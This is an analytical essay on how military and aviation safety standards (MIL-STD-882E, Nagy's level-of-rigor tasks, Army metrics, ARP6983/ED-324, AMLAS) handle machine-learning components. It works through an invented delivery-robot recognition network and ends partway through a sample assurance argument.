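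None of this tells them whether the network will mistake a stranger for the recipient. Modified condition/decision coverage shows how little a finished task can mean here. In many networks, each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds them up and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The program that runs the network makes this one decision in a loop. The decision has a single condition, so two tests are enough to cover it, one with a positive sum and one with a negative sum. A single photograph would almost certainly supply both, so the engineers could truthfully report full coverage of that code after testing the network on one picture.

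Whether the tasks are impossible or merely uninformative matters in practice to the official. If the contractor reports that it could not analyse the network's logic, the gap counts as a High risk. More funding would not close the gap, because nobody knows how to do the analysis, so the program manager must redesign the system to lower the index or ask a senior official to accept the risk. This is expensive, but the official who signs knows which analysis is missing.

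The outcome is worse if the contractor inspects the few thousand lines that run the network, achieves full coverage and reports the code analysis as complete. The program then has no missing task to record. Engineers judge the remaining risk by counting safeguards, and the official may never learn that nobody examined the part that chooses whom to approach. The table of minimum tasks allows this because it requires "analysis" of code without stating what the analysis should establish. But the Joint Services guide tells engineers to decide on the objectives of the analysis first, and a careful reviewer could use that step to object.

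One question Nagy and Sivapragasam listed at the start of their project was what it means to analyse architecture, design or code when even the developer has a limited understanding of how the network works. They also imagined safety engineers who know the function is dangerous but have no suitable tasks, a program manager who accepts the risk under pressure to meet a military requirement, and a soldier who assumes the system is safe. These descriptions are plausible, but they wrote them to plan the study and did not survey anyone.

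Their project also produced the best evidence that part of the procedure still works for machine learning. When they worked through the functional hazard analysis, they found no gaps in how it identifies safety-significant functions. The severity of a wrong delivery, the control category and the resulting index are the same whether or not the function contains machine learning. Officials can therefore still use the procedure to identify which learned functions are dangerous, and the difficulty begins only in later tasks.

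The control category can depend on a human being able to step in, but Kroll and Berzins point to a large body of research showing that people who supervise automated systems often misread which mode the system is in, grow tired of alarms, come to depend on the automation, and lose skills they no longer practise. A soldier with a stop button may therefore justify a better category on paper than in practice. Ordinary automation has the same weakness, but it matters more with learned components when reducing the software's control is the main alternative to inspecting it.

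### Whether the standard offers a substitute

The fourth premise describes the text correctly. The Department of Defense's general requirements contain no task designed for a learned component, and Green told a conference in October 2023 that MIL-STD-882E had no guidance on the subject. The cover letter he quotes describes the guidance as "woefully lacking". Its drafters, at the Air Force's materiel command in Ohio, had started a separate criticality matrix and index for artificial intelligence and had defined some tasks for contractors, but the matrix, index and level of rigor were unfinished.

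One reply is that programs can tailor the standard's tasks. If analysing a network's code would not be useful, a program could, with the buyer's approval, analyse the network's training data instead. The standard does not forbid this, so its lack of tasks for learned components does not force any program to field one without suitable work.

But permission to write new tasks does not help anyone decide which tasks would be enough. To tell whether a tailored list meets or exceeds the standard one, as the Department of Defense expects, someone must judge whether, for example, an audit of 50,000 images gives as much assurance as a review of 5,000 lines of code. The two have no common unit, and the standard gives no method for comparing them. The buyer and the contractor would have to debate the comparison while both are under schedule pressure.

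Guidance has also developed outside the standard. The Department of Defense's *UxS Precepts 2021* (2023), a guide to the safety of unmanned systems, has sections on safe machine learning and deterministic checkpoints. DeLuca's 2024 presentation on the standard's future lists the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence office among the specialist groups that work with the joint panel. Navy researchers have written tasks specifically for learned functions. A contract that cites only MIL-STD-882E does not bind the contractor to any of this guidance, so a program benefits only if someone in the buying office knows about it and puts it in the contract.

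### Whether the tasks reduce failures in ordinary software

The argument depends on inspection and testing giving officials good grounds for confidence in ordinary software. If these tasks never did, learned components have not broken the task model. Nobody has shown a reliable link between completing a prescribed set of tasks and achieving a particular failure rate, and two papers from 1993 help explain why.

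Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined how much anyone can learn from watching software work. Suppose a program fails at an unknown constant rate λ per hour and has run for *T* hours without failing. If every value of λ seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the program will survive another *t* hours is

T / (T + t)

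A truck's software that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has an even chance of running for the next 1,000 without one. To be 99.9% sure of those next 1,000 hours, its owners would need about 999,000 failure-free hours. The formula depends on the starting assumption, so someone with good reason to expect a low failure rate would need less evidence, but most of their confidence would then come from that reason rather than from testing. Littlewood and Strigini considered other sources of evidence, including good engineering practice, and concluded that even combined they could not validate the very low failure rates that designers claim for the most critical systems.

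Butler and Finelli (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Civil aviation commonly aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Running 1,000 copies of the software day and night would take about 114 years to accumulate that many hours. Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to avoid so much testing. Extrapolating from the rate at which testers find and fix faults also requires too much testing. Having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote helps as much as hoped only if the versions fail independently, which experiments cannot establish at such low failure rates.

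Both papers are about how hard it is to measure failure rates, and neither compares software built with the tasks to software built without them. They do show why such a comparison is so difficult for highly critical software, because nobody can show that a longer task list lowered a program's failure rate if that rate can't be measured.

*Air Vehicle Software Static Code Analysis* (German and Mooney, 2001) reports a count of faults in finished code, made for the British purchase of the C-130J Hercules transport aircraft. Analysts used tools that examine a program without running it. The developers had already taken the software through DO-178B, the civil aviation standard of the time, which, like MIL-STD-882E, required more work on more dangerous software. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, called for modified condition/decision coverage and more independent checking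 than Level B. The study is usually cited for finding errors with safety implications in code that had been through this process, and no discernible difference in quality between Level A and Level B code.

This exercise comes closer than the 1993 papers to a direct test of the task model, and it counts against the view that extra tasks reliably add safety. But it was small, covering only one aircraft, and an error in the code may never cause a failure in flight. The Level A functions may have been harder to write, which could hide a benefit from the additional work, and the two levels share most of their requirements. The exercise also did not include software developed without the process, so it cannot show that the tasks common to both levels were useless.

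In *Software Safety: Why Is There No Consensus?*, McDermid and Pumfrey (2001) made the more general complaint that standards in different industries disagree about which techniques suit a given level of danger, and that little evidence supports any of the choices. If the link between tasks and safety were well established, one would expect the standards' lists of techniques to be more alike.

This reply does not make the index 1 tasks adequate for deep networks. Code inspection finds faults in ordinary software, even if nobody can say how far it lowers the failure rate, but it finds far fewer of the faults that matter in a network. The reply does show that an official who approves ordinary software because the contractor has completed the tasks is also relying on professional judgement that the tasks are enough. That judgement is based on decades of experience, which the corresponding judgement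 about learned components does not yet have.

An advantage of learned components is that testers can often run them on far more cases than they could try with a whole vehicle. If a network has a constant error rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 3,000 error-free trials against lookalikes, testers could therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate was below one in a thousand. Showing that it was below one in a million would take about three million error-free trials, and a computer could process that many images far more easily than two robots could complete that many walks.

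The calculation assumes that the trials resemble the streets where the robots will work. The National Academies committee found that some assumptions behind learned components cannot be checked before deployment, particularly those about how the components respond to things unlike their training data. Three million images from a dry town in summer would leave the error rate on a wet night unknown, and more images of the same kind would not help.

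## Extending the existing tasks to machine learning

Many of the engineers who found these gaps in MIL-STD-882E wanted to fill them and keep the rest of the procedure. Nagy and Sivapragasam judged the old code-level tasks unworkable and, in the same paper, proposed new steps for learned functions. Nagy, an engineer at the Navy's weapons centre at China Lake, then turned those steps into a document that the government could order from a contractor.

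### The case for keeping the tasks

The government can buy a task through a contract. American defence contracts carry a Contract Data Requirements List (CDRL), which sets out the documents the contractor must deliver. In *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, Nagy (2022) proposes adding an AI Development Plan to that list and points to an existing type of technical report whose contents each program can define. A program office could therefore order new work on training data without waiting for the Department of Defense to revise its standard. If the contractor left the work undone, someone would have to pay for it or accept the risk, as happens now.

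Tasks also let reviewers compare programs. Nagy and Sivapragasam complain that companies and agencies each judge learned software in their own way, which gives inconsistent results and lowers trust. If two programs had recorded in the same format how often their networks misidentified a stranger as the recipient, a reviewer who had studied one could judge the other more quickly.

The reviewers are already in place too. The Navy has a Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, and the Army will not issue a weapon to soldiers until it has certified the weapon as safe, suitable and supportable. *Armaments Center Analysis of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Impacts* (Schumeg, 2022) lists the evidence Army reviewers use to assess safety, including a certificate from a fuze safety board and a formal acceptance of mishap risk. The results of new tasks could go to the same reviewers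 under the same authority. If the Pentagon replaced the tasks with written arguments, the reviewers would have to learn a new skill, the drawback Hamilton saw when Britain made that change.

The Pentagon has already begun to train engineers on this basis. *Workforce Development* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) describes an online course on the safety of AI systems, based on MIL-STD-882E and separate guidance about levels of rigor for machine learning. One lesson teaches students to identify evidence that a developer has completed the AI tasks.

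These advantages are all administrative, and even a useless task would have them. A contract can require it, two programs can report it in the same format, and a board can check that it was done. The case for the task model therefore depends on what a reviewer would learn from the new tasks.

### Which functions need extra work

Nagy and Sivapragasam avoided the debate over what counts as artificial intelligence by scoring functions on two properties. A function gets one point if its developers build the algorithm from approximations, such as simulated images, instead of an accurate equation, and another if they build it from a sample of a larger population. A function that scores 1 or 2 is an "AI type" and needs extra analysis.

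Engineers award the first point if another developer, working under the same conditions, could have produced different statistics. They award the second if the training set does not cover everything the function could encounter. The delivery robots' recognition network scores 2, because its developers train it mostly on synthetic street scenes and cannot photograph every passer-by. The supply truck's 20-metre braking rule scores 0.

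The test covers much more than machine learning. In his later paper, Nagy includes an algorithm that estimates a time from average speed when the real speeds will vary, and a decision tree that experts write by hand if its rules cover only some of the possible combinations. "AI type" is a misleading name for such software. The breadth is partly a strength, because Kroll and Berzins showed that hand-written expert systems also lack an explicit specification. But it adds paperwork for many ordinary functions. The score also doesn't distinguish between a brake-temperature curve with 4,096 outputs, all of which engineers can check, and an image network that nobody can check exhaustively.

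### Six recommendations

Three of the six recommendations add one column each to the functional hazard analysis. In these columns, engineers record the score and the chosen algorithm, explain why the function needs a learned component, and justify how much autonomy it has. The other three concern the subsystem hazard analysis, a later study of how individual parts of the system could cause a hazard. Nagy and Sivapragasam keep its usual format, add a column that groups the questions by subject, and supply questions on corrupted inputs and training data.

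For the robots' network, engineers would enter a score of 2 and the model type, a convolutional neural network, in the first new column. Because the network is deep, they must also state whether they have enough training data and whether they considered older, simpler methods. A good answer would show that errors on real photographs had stopped falling as the developers added training images, and report how a simpler method did on the same photographs.

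The next column is harder to fill in honestly. Nobody can write rules that pick one face out of a crowd. But the robots' purpose is to deliver a package to the right person, and ordinary code could identify a recipient who carries a coded radio tag. If the recipient can always carry one, the engineers should remove the network. To keep the network, they would need to explain why a tag is not enough, for instance because a thief could steal it.

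In the autonomy column, engineers document how a person or a conventional device could check the network. If neither could do so, they must describe the network's weaknesses, expected success rate and source of training data, and state whether outsiders will review that data.

Nagy and Sivapragasam wrote six questions about corrupted inputs. The answers below are invented for a case in which the infrared half of a robot's camera fails on the way to the recipient.

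| Question | A passing answer |
|---|---|
| Does the fault call for more training? | Yes. The network learned from pairs of colour and infrared images and would now receive colour alone. |
| Does it change what the training data must contain? | Yes. The set needs colour-only images from day, night and rain. |
| Will developers consider it when they choose an algorithm? | Yes. They will compare candidates on colour-only images as well as on pairs. |
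| Does the training set need to grow? | Yes, by 20,000 images. |
| Will enough data be hard to find? | No. Developers can blank out the infrared half of existing pairs. |
| Will the new data represent the real fault? | Yes for a dead sensor. A sensor that produces noise needs separate recordings. |

A reviewer could learn a lot from these answers without understanding the network. For example, a developer who had never considered a dead sensor would have to admit it or invent an answer that a test could disprove.

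The questions on training data start with whether the inputs come from several separate sources, one combined source, or a mixture. Nagy and Sivapragasam want training data to arrive as it will in the field. A network trained on matched colour and infrared pairs might perform badly if the robot delivers the two images half a second apart.

### Fourteen tasks in five stages

Nagy expanded this work into fourteen level-of-rigor tasks in conference slides with almost the same title, *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (2022). The tasks cover five stages of development: requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code, and test and evaluation.

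| Task | What engineers do | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI function type definition | Score the function on the two criteria | Requirements |
| 2. Justifying the AI function | Explain why ordinary code would not do | Requirements |
| 3. Justifying its autonomy | Explain why it needs so little supervision | Requirements |
| 4. Best practice: development | Answer questions about data, oversight and conditions in the field | Requirements, architecture, test |
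| 5. Training Set Alignment Test | Compare what the data should emphasise with what they do emphasise | Requirements, architecture, code |
| 6. Source to Attribute Ratios (StAR-n) matrix | Measure how much of the data contains the most important attributes | Requirements, architecture, code |
| 7. Best practice: data sets | Answer questions about whether the data are sufficient | Requirements, architecture, code |
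| 8. k-fold variation | Set random test data aside before developers see it | Requirements, test |
| 9. Missing and sparse data tables | Set targets for incomplete inputs and compare results with them | Requirements, design, test |
| 10. Confusion matrix | Count each kind of right and wrong answer | Design, test |
| 11. ROC or precision-recall analysis | Measure how well the model separates classes as its threshold changes | Design, code, test |
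| 12. Bias and variance | Balance fit to the training data against performance on new data | Design |
| 13. Subsystem hazard analysis format | Record hazards in the extended table | Design, code, test |
| 14. Best practice: algorithm | Answer questions about developing the algorithm | Design, code, test |

Nagy also defined five levels of confidence. Level 1 covers all five stages. Level 2 omits the code stage, level 3 also omits design, and level 4 includes only requirements and testing. Level 5 includes only the first four tasks at the requirements stage. Levels 1 to 3 follow the pattern of MIL-STD-882E, which drops code analysis at index 2 and design analysis at index 3.

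At the code stage, he takes analysing a neural network's code to mean examining the finished training set, because the data determine how the network behaves. Engineers calculate the measures in tasks 5 and 6 and compare them with the requirements they wrote earlier. This is much more useful than reading the loop that multiplies inputs by parameters.

But it has an awkward consequence if the levels correspond to the criticality indices, as their pattern suggests. A program that moved its recognition network from index 1 to index 2 would still write requirements for the training data, but would skip the stage at which engineers check most of them. The only remaining check would be the comparison in task 9, during testing. Dropping code inspection makes sense for ordinary software with good safeguards, because inspection takes a lot of work. Checking a training set against its requirements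 takes comparatively little, so a program would do well to keep that check at every level.

### The AI Development Plan

The first nine tasks produce the AI Development Plan, which consists of five documents:

- The AI Justification Report contains the results of tasks 1 to 3.
- The Best Practices Report contains task 4, with questions on whether the data represent the mission, how people will oversee the function, and how it will cope with the confusion of battle.
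- The Measurement Report covers the quality and quantity of the data (tasks 5 to 7).
- The Test and Evaluation Readiness Report (task 8) explains how the program will protect its test data and keep track of versions.
- The Missing and Sparse Class Tables (task 9) set numerical targets, which the developer later compares with actual results.

In the Training Set Alignment Test, specialists rank the attributes that the algorithm should learn from, and engineers rank the same attributes by how often they occur in the training data. They then combine the two rankings into one score out of 10. Nagy's worked example, with 17 attributes, scored 8.3. He suggests that a program might reasonably expect a score above 5, or even above 7.5.

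For the robots, specialists might rank the shape of the nose and jaw first and clothing last, because people change their clothes. If the synthetic images showed hundreds of coats on five faces, the score would be low, and the developers would have to add faces until the score passed. But the score measures what the images contain, not what the network learned from them. If every picture of the recipient happened to include a red door, the network might rely on the door, as the bear detector relied on snow, and the score could still be 8.3.

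The StAR-n matrix measures quantity. Engineers divide the attributes into primary ones and less important ones, and calculate two ratios for each class:

σ = primary attributes / all attributes

δ = training examples with primary attributes / all training examples

If 6 of 17 attributes are primary, and 2,100 of a class's 3,000 images contain them, σ is about 0.35 and δ is 0.70. The engineers plot this point on a ten-by-ten grid that the program has already coloured. In a green cell, they need only show the data, the success rates and the alignment score. In a yellow cell, they must also argue that the algorithm can handle the unexpected, and in a red cell they must also explain how someone will monitor it. Asking for more evidence as the data get worse is a good idea, but each program colours its own grid, so the same pair of ratios could be green in one program and red in another. A reviewer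 comparing the two programs would first have to compare their grids, which weakens the claim that common tasks make programs comparable.

Task 8 is the easiest to check. Someone must set aside randomly chosen test data before any developer sees it, and Nagy suggests reserving all the real data for testing if there isn't much of it. The robots' developers have plenty of synthetic images and some real photographs. The developers would pass if they had sealed the photographs before training began and logged everyone who opened them. Nagy proposes a blockchain for this log, though ordinary access controls would probably do. The drawback is that the network would have trained on no real photographs.

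Task 9 comes closest to setting an acceptance threshold. Before development, the program writes down the success rate it expects with complete data and with various kinds of incomplete data, and how much variation it will tolerate. For the robots, it might allow one wrong match in 1,000 when both images are available, and require the package to stay locked if the infrared image is missing. The developer then records the results in a matching table. Nagy's templates have placeholder letters instead of numbers, so the program must set its own targets based on the hazard.

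Nagy acknowledges that this approach is limited because a model is by definition not trained for surprises, surprises always happen in war, and nobody can predict how a model will behave on inputs outside the expected range.

### Giving the software less control

Nagy and Sivapragasam advise adding new tasks and also reducing how much safety depends on a learned function. For the robots, reducing that dependence means reaching the Redundant Fault Tolerant category, where the code-level tasks no longer apply.

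*Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021) describes a way to find where checks could go. Engineers break a mission into small jobs and give each a row in a table. They colour each row to show how well the machine can do the job and how well a person could help, from green for reliable to red for incapable. They then consider whether the person can observe what the machine is doing, predict its next move and direct it to do something else. A row with only one path to success reveals a single point of failure.

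Nagy and Miller's table for the robots has fifteen rows. The operator's screen has seven controls, which let the operator steer a robot manually, follow its actions and change who receives the package, cancel a delivery, check the recipient by eye, abort the mission, change the success threshold, and switch from a learned method to a conventional one. For the row on recognising the recipient, Nagy and Miller rely on a person to check the face the robot sees.

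They argue that a function becomes less critical once it involves a person, and that nobody then needs to check its code. This doesn't follow for the robots, because an operator who can only stop a delivery leaves the index at 1. The "cancel" control works this way, since the delivery goes ahead if the operator does nothing. Having the operator check the face by eye lowers the index only if that check unlocks the package and the radio tag backs up the operator.

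The main objection is that people supervise automation badly, according to research that Kroll and Berzins cite. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the safety driver, whose job was to take over if the software failed, had been looking at her phone. One crash cannot show how often supervisors fail, but the driver's role was very similar to that of a soldier watching a robot's video feed.

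The protection a supervisor adds depends on how many errors he or she catches. Suppose the network picks the wrong person once in 1,000 deliveries. A soldier who catches nine errors in ten reduces that to one in 10,000. If the strangers who fool the network often fool the soldier too, so that he or she catches only half the errors, the rate is one in 2,000. The control category is the same in both cases because engineers assign it from the design and do not have to measure how many errors the soldier catches.

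Nagy and Miller recognise part of the problem. They list over-reliance among the ways such systems fail, and say that final approval is meaningless if the user lacks the knowledge to judge the algorithm's output. They propose a better screen and training, but give no measurements of how well operators perform with either. They answer "Not completely" to their own question of whether the analysis solves the problem of evaluating learned components.

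The third of the six recommendations offers a better solution by allowing conventional hardware or software to provide the check. Boredom does not affect a tag reader, and engineers can read and test its code. If a person must remain in the loop, testers can insert strangers' faces into the video and count how many the operator stops. Neither remedy suits every weapon. An operator can spend a minute on a package delivery, but a system that must shoot down an incoming missile may have only seconds. Nagy and Miller acknowledge that a human check may not be feasible in some systems, and that someone may then have to accept the risk.

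### The Army's measurements

The US Army has approached the same problem through measurement. Schumeg, who works at the Army's Armaments Center, which develops guns and ammunition, told a conference in March 2022 that the level of rigor needed adapting to the way developers build AI. *Summary of DEVCOM AC Work on Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Schumeg and Werner, 2023) still described a plan to "develop/modify" the tasks and metrics. The center had taken part in a workshop on the subject and was helping to lead an Army working group on AI safety. The paper sketches a sequence in which engineers choose algorithms and data, curate the data, train the model, test it, approve it and then use experience from its use to update the requirements. Schumeg and Werner want the data set to be complete and certified before training starts. They do not publish a list of tasks comparable to the Navy's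 fourteen.

The center did pay for research that could supply pass marks. Werner, Schumeg and colleagues, in *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models*, describe work by the company OptTek and the University of Alabama in Huntsville. One result is a safety score, which adjusts a model's accuracy for the consequences of each kind of right and wrong answer. They suggest rating those consequences by the severity criteria in MIL-STD-882E, which would leave less to expert opinion.

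Suppose two versions of the robots' network each make 100 mistakes in 10,000 trials, so both are 99% accurate. Version A picks a stranger 10 times and overlooks the recipient 90 times, while version B picks a stranger 90 times and overlooks the recipient 10 times. If picking a stranger is 100 times as harmful as overlooking the recipient, A's errors add up to 10 × 100 + 90 = 1,090 units of harm and B's to 90 × 100 + 10 = 9,010, more than eight times as many. The accuracy figures don't reflect this difference. The factor of 100 is still a judgement, because the Department of Defense ranks severity without stating how many injuries equal a death.

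Werner and colleagues also describe six measures of data quality, each between 0 and 1. They cover consistent representation, completeness, the accuracy of inputs and of labels, the share of unique examples, and the balance between classes. A program could set a minimum for each. The researchers can also deliberately degrade a data set to a chosen quality and see how much worse the system performs, which would help a program set those minimums.

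Their most useful method is a deliberate search for failures. They took an open-source network that steers a simulated car behind another, and used an optimisation program to look for movements of the lead car that would make the network behave dangerously. It found some that led to a collision and others that sent the following car off the road. Another search, for unwanted turns, found only situations that could not occur within the simulation's normal limits. A reviewer learns more from a search like this than from a developer's assurance that the data are representative, although a search that finds nothing does not prove the network safe.

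### Civil aviation's process standard

Civil aviation is the closest parallel outside defence because it also requires more process for more dangerous software. In 2019, SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee to write a standard for learned components. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324.

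According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, developers apply the process to a "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models together with the data processing they need. Developers must meet objectives whose number and type depend on how severely a failure would affect safety. The committee requires a functional hazard analysis first, as in MIL-STD-882E, and keeps the existing standards for the rest of the aircraft. It treats the safety of a learned model largely as a matter of meeting performance thresholds, so developers need measured results as well as completed activities.

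The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It leaves out human factors and information security. Developers also can't use it for software above development assurance level C, the third of five levels, or above the equivalent levels for air traffic systems. The robots' recognition network would need level A, two levels above the limit. Nagy's scheme, by contrast, prescribes its fullest set of tasks where the most confidence is needed. The committee's engineers, who have long experience of process standards, have not yet endorsed one for such functions, though their caution does not prove that Nagy's tasks fail there.

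The work is also late. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comments until mid-September that year. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and the supporting information and worked use cases with a target date of 30 June 2027. Meanwhile, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported in September that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency was working towards requirements for particular domains of aviation.

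### Questions without pass marks

Several of the Navy's tasks consist only of questions. In task 7, for example, developers must answer "How do you know if the quality and quantity of Training Data is sufficient?" The official who accepts the risk needs this question answered more than any other, but Nagy does not say what answer would be good enough. For the autonomy column, developers state whether an independent source will review their data, and why or why not. A contractor could complete this task by writing "No, because the budget does not allow it."

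Defenders can reply that the standard's existing tasks have the same weakness, since they call for "analysis" without defining a good one. Experienced reviewers can recognise a competent design review, and they could learn to recognise a competent review of training data. A program can also write its own thresholds into the AI Development Plan, as Nagy invites it to do in the tables for missing data. This reply is fair, but the program office setting those thresholds would be under pressure to field the weapon, and a reviewer would still need reasons to believe the thresholds were high enough.

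The other weakness is that the tasks have had little testing. The team applied them to fictional robots, wrote a simulation to generate the training data, and built part of the system. In 2021 they had finished analysing the designs of the learned functions but were still implementing them. They demonstrated the subsystem hazard analysis on the planner's Naïve Bayes classifier, which they chose because it was simple. An analyst can read every probability in such a model, so it is the kind of component that least needs new tasks. The team did not publish a comparable worked analysis of the recognition network, where the old tasks fail.

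The Army's researchers applied their methods to actual models, a forest-cover classifier and the simulated car, but neither was a weapon. None of these projects compared systems built with and without the new tasks, or reported failures in the field. The courses that DeLuca and Vega describe show that the Pentagon is adopting the approach, but not that it works.

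## How an assurance argument for a learned component is built

Nagy's task 7 requires developers to say how they know that their training data are sufficient, but it does not require them to persuade anyone. Engineers who build an assurance case have to defend their answer by setting out their reasoning step by step, so that a reviewer who disagrees can point to the step that fails.

### The parts of an argument

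The contractor's safety case for the supply truck contains most of the parts of an argument. A claim is a statement that could be true or false, and the main claim here is that the truck is safe on the roads of one base. The strategy is the reasoning that divides this claim into smaller ones about the detector, the brakes and the camera. The context fixes the meaning of the terms and the conditions under which a claim holds, such as daylight and the speed limit. An assumption is something the engineers rely on without proving, such as that nobody has disabled the truck's speed limiter. The evidence consists of test results, analyses, reviews and records.

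Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree in one of two notations, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) or Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). In GSN, claims are called goals and pieces of evidence are called solutions. Engineers link each goal to the strategies, smaller goals and solutions that support it, and attach contexts, assumptions and justifications at the side. CAE has fewer elements, with only claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. An assumption in CAE is an unsupported claim.

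Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the British consultancy Adelard, use CAE and limit its arguments to five kinds. An engineer can divide a claim into parts, replace it with a claim about something equivalent, make a vague term precise, calculate or prove a value, or attach evidence directly. Each step also needs a side claim explaining why the supporting claims are enough to establish the main one. If engineers replace "the network recognises people on real streets" with "the network recognises people in our test photographs", the side claim is that the photographs resemble the streets, and most of the doubt about the network concerns that resemblance. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that outlines of a case often omit side claims to save space, but say that a real case must include them.

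Many arguments have a similar structure, so engineers write patterns, which are arguments with blanks for the details of a particular system. Paterson and colleagues provide one in GSN for each stage of AMLAS. They warn that an engineer who reuses an argument where it does not apply can produce a dangerous result.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS for components that learn from labelled examples before entering service. Safety engineers carry out eighteen activities alongside the developers' work, and the last activity in each stage is to fill in the argument pattern. If a later stage goes badly, they return to an earlier one. For example, if the component fails in fog during verification, they might rewrite the requirements and collect more foggy images.

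| Stage | Inputs | Main activities | Evidence produced | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Decide which safety requirements the component must meet | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets its safety requirements in the stated environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | Component requirements; system and environment descriptions | Translate them into requirements on the model; validate the translation | Model requirements; validation results | The model requirements keep the intent of the component requirements |
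| 3. Data | Model requirements | Write data requirements; produce three data sets; check them | Justified data requirements; log of how the data were made; validation results | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Model learning | Model requirements; development and internal test data | Train candidate models; test them; choose one | Development log; internal test results | The way the developers built the model was sufficient |
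| 5. Verification | The model; its requirements; verification data | Test on data the developers have not seen; prove properties where possible | Test and proof results; justification of the verification data | The model meets its requirements on new inputs |
| 6. Deployment | The model; system and environment descriptions; specification of the target hardware and software | Record assumptions; check the platform; test the integrated component | Assumptions log; platform validation report; integration test plan and results | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the real system |

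Scoping ties the component to its hazards, because the same detector may be safe in one vehicle and dangerous in another. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop at stop signs. Engineers first decide how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and divide that figure by the number of signs it will encounter. Each sign appears in many camera frames, so they then work out how many of those frames the detector must find it in for the car to stop comfortably. They end up requiring the detector to find a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a nonexistent sign in less than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

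If the camera takes 30 frames a second, a detector just inside the limit on false signs could report one about every three seconds, and a car that braked each time would cause rear-end collisions. The requirement is safe only if the braking software ignores detections that last a frame or two. A reviewer could check for this behavior in the system description, which is part of the argument's context.

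In the second stage, engineers turn these requirements into a minimum score and a set of variations under which the model must still reach it, so that developers can train and test against them. For the car, they require a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This standard score runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes. The model must meet this minimum across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs.

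This is the weakest step in the worked example. Paterson and colleagues themselves write that a single threshold is seldom enough for safety. A detector could reach 0.90 with few false signs and many missed ones, or the reverse, and these errors cause different accidents. The engineers would have to show that any detector that reaches the score also meets all three original requirements. The pattern includes a separate claim that the new requirements are a valid version of the old ones, so skipping this step would be noticed. Experts can support this claim by reviewing the translation, or engineers can simulate a vehicle whose detector just meets the new requirements and observe the results.

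The third stage depends on treating data as a specification, as the National Academies committee also recommends. Engineers write requirements for four properties:

- Relevance means that the data resemble what the component will meet in service.
- Completeness means that they cover the variations listed in the second stage.
- Accuracy concerns the measurements and labels.
- Balance means that there are enough examples of each class.

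For completeness, the car's engineers ask for images of every viable combination of conditions. There are up to 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, so 100 images of each would come to as many as 172,800 pictures of stop signs alone. The engineers also report where the data fall short. Their images come from Germany, so they remove road signs that Britain does not use. The images were taken with a different camera, though one with the same resolution. Too few show heavy rain, so the engineers add synthetic ones. A reviewer can dispute any of these remedies, for instance because rain drawn onto a dry photograph might lack the reflections of a wet road.

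The developers use one data set to build models and a second, the internal test data, to compare them. People independent of the developers collect and manage the third, the verification data.

During model learning, the developers log each decision and the reason for it. In the example, they start from a network that had worked in a self-driving truck, reasoning that a truck's camera captures similar scenes. They train many candidates and pick the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. This stage most resembles the American task lists, since much of its evidence is a record that competent people made sensible choices.

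Verification data should be harder than the data in the earlier stages. Paterson and colleagues want verifiers to look for failures and to include more difficult scenes than ordinary driving would produce, such as a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk. They also suggest mathematical proof where it is feasible. Engineers can use a tool called DeepCert to represent the amount of fog as ε and prove that no image in the verification set will be misclassified while ε stays below a certain value. The proof covers only those images and that model of fog, and such proofs remain impractical for large networks.

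The last stage deals with changes after training. The car's computer needs a lighter version of the software library, which stores the network's parameters with less precision, so the engineers rerun their tests on the car's own hardware. They also decide how to monitor the component in service. If a monitor detects that conditions have moved outside the stated environment, the vehicle must have a fallback, such as a second sensor or a controlled stop.

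### An argument for the delivery robots

The same steps can produce an argument for the robots' recognition network. Suppose the package unlocks only if the network reports a match and a radio tag worn by the recipient returns the right code. The program accepts one wrong delivery in 100,000. The numbers below are invented.

- Claim 1: Wrong delivery is acceptably unlikely in the stated environment.
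  - Context: One robot walks the streets of one named town, by day or night, in anything up to moderate rain.
  - Context: "Acceptably unlikely" means at most one wrong delivery in 100,000.
  - Strategy: Multiply the rate at which the network picks a stranger by the share of those errors that the tag fails to stop.
  - Assumption: A stranger who fools the network is no more likely than other passers-by to be near the recipient's tag.
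  - Claim 2: The tag stops at least 99 of every 100 wrong matches.
    - Evidence: Range tests of the tag reader and a review of the code that controls the lock.
  - Claim 3: The network picks a stranger in at most one delivery in 1,000.
    - Assumption: The robot examines at most 20 strangers on each delivery.
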